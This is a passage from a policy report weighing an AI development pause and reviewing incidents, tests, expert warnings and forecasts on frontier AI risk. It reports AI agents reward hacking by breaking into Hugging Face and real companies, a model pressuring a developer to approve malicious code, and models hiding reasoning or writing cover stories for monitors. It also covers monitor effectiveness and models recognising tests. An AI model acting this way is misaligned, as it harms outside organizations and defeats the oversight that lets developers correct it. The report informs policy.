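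Opponents also argue that researchers cannot learn to control more capable models without building them. That will be true at some point, but researchers are far from understanding the models they already have, so they would still have work to do during a pause.

### What a halt would cost

Casar himself expressed excitement about the "medical breakthroughs" that AI might bring, and a long halt would delay some of them. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would one day prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would, by a rough calculation, lead to some 600,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance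 by more than about 0.4 points.

By this arithmetic even a modest reduction in risk would justify a pause. But the calculation assumes that a pause would lower the risk and would only delay the benefits. A pause could raise the risk if chips accumulated during it and developers advanced suddenly when it ended. Restricting data centers as well as training, as Slotkin proposes, would reduce that danger.

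The economic cost would come sooner. AI-related shares fell worldwide on September 14, after leaders of some of the largest companies merely called for a slower pace, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A sharp fall in investment would hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI, and Congress would face pressure to lift the halt early.

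### Amodei's condition

The argument that regulation would help China is stronger against a halt than against a testing requirement, because a halt that lasted longer than the American lead would erase it. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement for this reason.

Supporters reply that Chinese developers learn from American models and want American chips, so a halt combined with tighter export controls would slow them too. They also argue that the United States could press China for a treaty more credibly if it had stopped first, and that the first country to build a superintelligence gains nothing if nobody can control it. The last argument is decisive for anyone who accepts its premise. The first is weaker because Chinese developers can make progress on their own.

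According to Newsweek, Anthropic's Dario Amodei would accept a verifiable pause if it was "truly global" and included China, but he thinks this is unlikely. He instead proposes that companies "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation" while the United States controls chip exports, rapidly tightens security at laboratories and cracks down on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers. He believes these measures would slow China enough for democracies to slow down too.

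A longer lead does give developers more time for safety work. But nobody has said how fast a "paced" frontier should move, and a company could spend the extra months building more capable models. Export controls would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, which is a reason for Congress to examine the proposal carefully, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause as well. If every developer sets that condition, none has to stop. Congress could meet part of the condition by requiring all American developers to pause at once, but only a treaty could bind other countries. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause exists. That doubt seems stronger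 for a president acting alone than for Congress, which has wide power to ban commercial activities.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

A treaty would need a way to detect cheating. Frontier training is easier to monitor than most software work because it needs large numbers of specialized chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and check where they go. Satellites can spot the largest data centers by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

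Finding a data center does not reveal what its chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to check whether they produced the saved snapshots. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that countries could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and protected channels for whistleblowers. All the methods still needed research, and no country has used such a system to enforce an AI treaty.

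The difficulty of verifying a halt depends heavily on the threshold. About 1,600 H100 chips running at a realistic speed could complete 10^25 operations in six months. They would need roughly two megawatts, about as much as 2,000 American homes use on average, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would take some 160,000 chips and more than 200 megawatts, which would be very hard to hide. Inspectors could therefore verify a halt on the largest training runs much sooner than a halt at the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill.

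Smugglers make the small sites harder to find. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, and about 1 percent of that would be enough for the warehouse. A lasting treaty would also have to lower its threshold as training methods improved.

Within the United States, employees may be better than satellites at revealing violations of a halt. A secret project at a large company would need many engineers, any of whom could report it. This safeguard is weaker in a country where the government runs the project and punishes people who report it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its weapons program for years.

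The Sanders–Casar bill would make the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Trump, however, told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked that week for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call. Such inspections would let both governments test verification methods before either had to rely on them for its security, though they would not stop anyone from training a model.

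## What incidents and tests show about the risks

People who want a halt and people who want no new law cite much of the same evidence about frontier AI. Most of it dates from 2025 and 2026. AI companies produced a large share of it by testing their own models or publishing what went wrong. Government testers, academics and nonprofit groups produced the rest, often with access that a company had granted on its own terms.

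### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed account of the July 2026 attack comes from OpenAI, whose models carried it out. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company spent May and June training several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended the AI agents running on these models to work separately and, for many tasks, without internet access, but the agents found ways around both limits. An internal team noticed signs of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. They repaired the damage and let testing resume.

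The tests measured how well the models could exploit flaws in software. Agents that got stuck on hard tasks began looking for answers on other companies' systems, and around July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure before a security alert on July 19 led staff to start shutting the tests down. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on July 20 and announced this on July 21.

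The damage was modest by the companies' accounts, far below the $1 billion or 50 casualties that the FRONTIER Act treats as catastrophic. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. OpenAI said its own customers' data was safe.

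The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had no authority to attack an outside company but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

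This shows that a model can do serious damage just by pursuing an ordinary task too persistently. It is poor evidence that AI systems secretly want power.

OpenAI had run the tests without many of the protections it applies to its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In later experiments, the instructions and software used with the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its system for monitoring a model's written reasoning, which it had not used on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had since improved the monitors with the incident in mind, so this finding may overstate how well they would have worked at the time.

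OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its next models in response. In late August, its largest planned run of that kind of training was still on hold. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, in which case safeguards at one company will not be enough.

### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found six in which the models had broken into the systems of real organizations. These six runs made up three incidents, which Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each incident, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because Anthropic and Irregular, an outside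 testing firm, had misunderstood each other about how Irregular had set up the test.

In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on the public internet for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an unreleased research model compromised one company's application. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

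The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a live system and continued. Mythos 5 suspected early on that its target was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on its computer was in 2026. The research model, which was the newest, stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found this encouraging but warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

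In July the company judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, reported a case that a faulty setup could not explain, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one run it pressured a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

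By the end of August, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems. These were motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward the conclusion that lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in test runs that the search had overlooked, while they were gathering records for an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found nothing else as severe. The new search was thorough, but it relied on one of Anthropic's own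 models to judge the conduct of others, and the January break-in had gone unnoticed for six months.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

An incident proves that something can happen, but to estimate how often it happens, a legislator also needs to know how many times it could have happened. Published rates vary widely. Anthropic's July search found about one break-in per 23,500 runs, while Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in about one in five runs at AISI.

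Neither figure describes ordinary use. Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have reached the internet, including those in which it may never have tried. AISI counted 43 attempts at one exercise, with the internet connection open and the usual safeguards off. That is so few that the true rate, even for that exercise, could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent. A test of hacking ability also asks the model to attack something, so its results are little guide to everyday use.

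Disclosure distorts the picture too. The public knows about these cases because the developers looked for them and chose to publish.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told its clients that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Since then, AISI's report, the fourth Anthropic case, and Meta's disclosure that one of its models had reached outside systems have made it harder to blame a single careless team. They do not show how often a released model with its safeguards on would do the same.

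### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

No AI developer has disclosed a comparable incident with a biological weapon, so the evidence on that risk comes mainly from experiments. The most informative kind is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI.

The largest such study in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

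Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five people in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The trial does not show that AI gave no help, because so few people succeeded that it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

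Other results from the same trial point to some benefit. On one core task, growing human cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But it is probably the best single summary of how much the models of mid-2025 could help a beginner, which was modestly at most and possibly not at all.

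Some conditions of the trial made the AI group's task easier than a real attacker's would be. The developers' safety filters were off, and the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials. In other ways, the trial may have understated the danger, because participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

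*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

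Earlier tests had given the same cause for alarm. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a note for the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial. Anthropic ran a small trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. People who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for those who used only the internet. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on the model as a precaution. None of these tests required anyone to keep cells alive or make a procedure work.

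Two explanations for the gap have different implications for policy. The first is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills, which a chatbot cannot teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which fits this view. If it is right, better models may not make novices much more dangerous. The second is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, in which case novices would become more dangerous as models improve.

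Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The researchers, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reread the participants' conversations and lab notebooks, concentrating on a task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve people went on to succeed, which is 21 percent of 56 but 41 percent of 29, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed.

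The 41 percent is an upper estimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. More importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the newer models handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial could therefore show a larger effect.

### Why a null result expires

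Even if the AI models in the 2025 trial could not help a novice make a virus, their successors might. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so a finding of no effect can become outdated in a way that it would not for a drug, which does not change.

Test results that show a danger stay relevant longer than results that show none. If a model from 2025 had clearly helped novices, a more capable model would very probably help them too, unless its developer had added effective safeguards. A legislator should therefore give a reassuring test on an old model less weight than an alarming one. This holds even for someone who thinks the risk is small, because it depends on how the technology changes.

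The null result still has some value because it showed that, in 2025, high scores on biology questions did not translate into success in the laboratory. Anyone who cites such scores for a newer model should have to explain why that has changed.

SecureBio has tested newer models, but not with novices in a laboratory. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, draws on several weeks' access to OpenAI's latest model before its release in November. SecureBio judged the model highly capable in biology but found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a sudden jump. With OpenAI's outer layer of filters switched off, an early version rarely refused to help with requests about evading biosecurity screening, though versions with the full set of product safeguards always refused. After SecureBio found this weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that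 refused every such request.

### Tests of cyber ability

Researchers can test hacking more realistically than biology because both the test and the real activity take place on a computer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

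Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The test left out some of Firefox's defenses, so these attacks would not have worked on an ordinary user. Even so, a test of Opus 4.6 would have been out of date within weeks and a badly misleading guide to what Anthropic's next model could do.

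Anthropic has a commercial interest in impressive results, so independent confirmation matters. AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no staff defending it. The result is therefore better evidence about poorly defended companies than about, say, a large bank.

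Because of these abilities, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, mainly so that they could repair their software. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, using the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. A person familiar with the group said it had not used the model for hacking. The group needed no advanced technique to get in, and a spy agency could presumably have done the same.

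CAISI has published few evaluation results for members of Congress to cite, and even fewer about American models. Its most detailed early report, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted in their work.

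Those findings are useful evidence about safeguards, and they undermine the idea that all developers take similar care. They provide little evidence about catastrophic risk, because CAISI measured whether models would comply, not how much damage they could do. The Commerce Department also used the report to promote American AI over Chinese AI, which is a reason for other testers to repeat the tests.

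CAISI has found faults in American products too. In July 2025 it discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. There is no such public account of most of the evaluations, so legislators have to rely on briefings to learn what CAISI has found about the most capable American models.

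Tests are also becoming too easy to measure the limits of advanced models' abilities. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not reliably handle research projects lasting several weeks on its own, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. METR based that conclusion on background trends and information from Anthropic as well as on the test.

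### What METR concluded about Anthropic's models

Since testing alone can no longer put an upper limit on how dangerous a model might be, developers increasingly make written arguments that their models are safe, and outsiders assess those arguments. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe if one of these judgements proved wrong.

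METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on some examples in the confidential version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

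Both sides in Congress can cite this review accurately. Opponents of binding duties can point out that an independent evaluator judged the risk to be low. Supporters can respond that the evaluator did so because the model was not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so the finding offers no reassurance about more capable models. Anthropic has already released several newer models that the review does not cover.

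The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But legislators cannot know whether companies have blocked other reviews written under similar terms.

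Anthropic claimed in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR examined this claim in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and did not think the company's report adequately supported it.

METR later returned to the subject with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a level of ability the company had set in advance as a sign of approaching danger. An outside expert and a developer can disagree about whether a model has crossed the developer's own threshold, even when both see the same internal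 data. Any statute that attaches duties to such a threshold will face the same problem.

The public can check little of the reasoning. For a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could help competitors. METR could still state its broad conclusions and disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, but the redactions mean that members of Congress must either trust METR's judgement or obtain the evidence themselves.

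### How strong the evidence is for each risk

The evidence for cyber misuse is strong and consistent across laboratory tests, outside confirmation and real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the work, and the attackers got into a small number of their targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by Bengio and colleagues, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Its contributors broadly agree that criminals and governments already use AI in their attacks.

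The size of the eventual harm is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and none of the incidents described here caused close to a billion dollars of damage. A legislator can say with confidence that AI makes skilled hacking cheaper and more widely available, but predicting that it will soon cause a catastrophe, such as a long power grid failure, requires further assumptions about how well utilities defend themselves and who would want to attack them.

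There is moderately good evidence that models can supply expert knowledge useful for biological misuse, but weak evidence that this would enable a novice to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This caution was reasonable, but the test results do not establish that the help would have been enough. The 2025 laboratory trial suggests that it usually was not, but the trial tested models that are now well over a year old.

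Almost all of this research also concerns beginners. Trained biologists might gain more from AI because they can recognize wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues make the same point to explain why their results differ from studies in which AI sped up the work of professional scientists. Far fewer people have this training than lack it, but a small amount of help could matter most for them.

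Loss of control is the hardest of the risks to assess, because the evidence is strong for its mild forms and weak for its extreme ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported that their models repeatedly exceeded the limits of a test and harmed outsiders. Nobody has shown that a model could keep itself running against determined human opposition, or that it would try. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities for that kind of takeover but were improving at relevant ones, such as working alone for long periods, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely a takeover was. The July attack confirmed that systems were improving in this way, though OpenAI's staff stopped the agents once they noticed them.

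The newest models behave better in such tests, but testers disagree about why. Anthropic and AISI both examined Mythos 5 and several other models after the August incident and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive, according to XenoSpectrum. They disagreed about whether later models had improved because of better training or because they had become better at recognizing tests. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

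## What expert warnings, forecasts and polls can support

Members of Congress also act on what people tell them. People close to the Senate's September 2026 talks on AI said the urgency came largely from one researcher's resignation, not from any test. Speeches on AI often mix such warnings with forecasts and opinion polls, but the three support different conclusions. A warning is a reason to investigate, a forecast can help a legislator weigh a law's drawbacks against the harm it might prevent, and a poll shows what voters want.

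### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, 27, resigned on September 8 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not decide alone whether to continue.

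Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...".

Hubinger is about as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and his employer would surely have preferred him to say that it did. A committee could check his statement by asking for the company's research plans. But his 10 percent figure is a personal estimate of something that has never happened, and his job gives him no special way to measure it.

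### The Axios report on unreleased models

Mills (2026) reported in Axios on November 24 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

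Two dozen sources cannot show how common this view is at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The July statement by more than 1,300 AI company employees is better evidence of how far concern has spread, though its signers did not call any particular model too dangerous to release.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied the problem. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If that is right, a law that applied only at public release would not cover the models that worry these employees most.

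### What insiders know and how they may be biased

Insiders see unreleased models, failed tests and warnings that managers overrule, which outsiders usually learn about months later, if at all. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him and hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. Only an insider could have given that testimony. Saunders also said that AI able to match people at most work might arrive in as little as three years. That forecast was a guess, though one informed by his experience.

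Testimony has some advantages over a post on X or an anonymous quotation, because members can ask follow-up questions and knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But committee leaders choose the witnesses, so a panel of three worried scientists does not show that most scientists are worried.

Even a specific prediction can be hard to judge. In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned senators that within two or three years AI could help more people carry out biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, and the evidence on how much AI helps novices is still too mixed to say with confidence whether he was right.

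Insiders' warnings could overstate the risk for several reasons. People who fear AI are more likely to go into safety research, and Anthropic has recruited on its reputation for caution. Skeptics also suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, which might help sell shares. Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and said he was leaving the industry, so a commercial motive is hard to see in his case.

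Other pressures discourage employees from speaking out. Employees often own shares in the company, depend on its goodwill for their next job and owe it confidentiality. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to promise not to criticize it. There is no reason to expect the opposing pressures to cancel out exactly, and a legislator cannot tell from outside which are stronger.

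A committee can avoid much of this problem by asking for records, since the results in a test log don't depend on its author's motives. Mills's sources claimed, for instance, that models had escaped containment, which such records could confirm or refute. According to Ya Libnan, the September negotiators discussed a related approach, which was to let the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. A senator could support that because of Coxon's warning without believing his prediction.

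### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15 percent of those they contacted. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but respondents who had given the subject little thought also gave a median of 5 percent, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey.

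*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) is more useful to Congress than earlier work because it covers smaller harms and nearer dates. It surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions. The average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks, and 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even when the experts assumed practical safeguards.

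These figures would be easy to misquote in a hearing. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is about five times the cybercrime losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The 21.5 percent figure therefore covers any of these outcomes, not just a million deaths. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

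The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing panel on AI. One round in 2025 included 277 experts from computer science, industry, economics and think tanks, 58 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

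Panelists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. The experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 16 to 18 percent chance of such an event by 2031.

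The threshold for deaths is close to the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, so this is the most relevant forecast for members considering that bill. But the forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. If a power company's own small model caused a fatal blackout, the event would count toward the forecast, even though a law on frontier developers would not have prevented it.

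The institute also asked about a disaster in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a disaster at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the figures rose to 1 percent and 10 percent.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

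Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. AI researchers also revised their forecasts quickly. In 2022 they gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later Grace and colleagues found that the date had moved to 2047.

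In both cases people underestimated how fast AI would improve. The 2026 panel expected rapid progress to make a global disaster several times as likely, so if forecasters still underestimate the pace, their own reasoning implies that their overall estimates of the danger are too low. Underestimating progress does not by itself prove that they underestimate the harm, since faster progress could also bring better defenses.

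The choice of respondents matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of a Harvard audience who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50 percent, ten times the figure from AI researchers on a similar question.

Survey answers also depend on how the question is asked. When researchers at University College London let AI researchers describe their concerns in their own words, only 3 percent raised extinction, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That result is compatible with a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, because someone who holds that estimate may still mention misinformation first. AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, notes that the London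 survey had a response rate of only 4 percent.

### Whether experts disagree too much to guide a law

Well-known AI researchers have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anywhere from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Some of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe, but an opponent of legislation can still fairly ask how Congress could base a law on estimates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

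The usual reply is that wide disagreement about a severe harm is itself a reason for concern, since nobody would drive across a bridge if engineers disagreed this widely about its safety. Suppose a legislator finds two experts equally credible, and one puts the chance of disaster at 0.01 percent and the other at 10 percent. The average is about 5 percent, 500 times the lower estimate. To bring the average below 0.1 percent, the legislator would have to give the more worried expert less than about a 1 percent chance of being right.

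The arithmetic is correct, but relying on it would let anyone with a frightening enough number dominate the debate. A legislator therefore has to ask why an expert should be believed before giving the estimate any weight. Expert disagreement also does not show which remedy would work, so it is a better argument for paying to learn more than for any particular restriction.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, argues in the FAQ that any policy on a new technology, including a decision to leave it alone, relies on guesses about the future. She thinks the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision, though she warns against acting on the exact numbers.

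Experts disagree less about the smaller disasters that most of the bills address than about extinction. The panel's experts and superforecasters both thought that an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was more likely than not by 2050. A member of Congress can vote on the FRONTIER Act without deciding whether LeCun or Yampolskiy is right about extinction.

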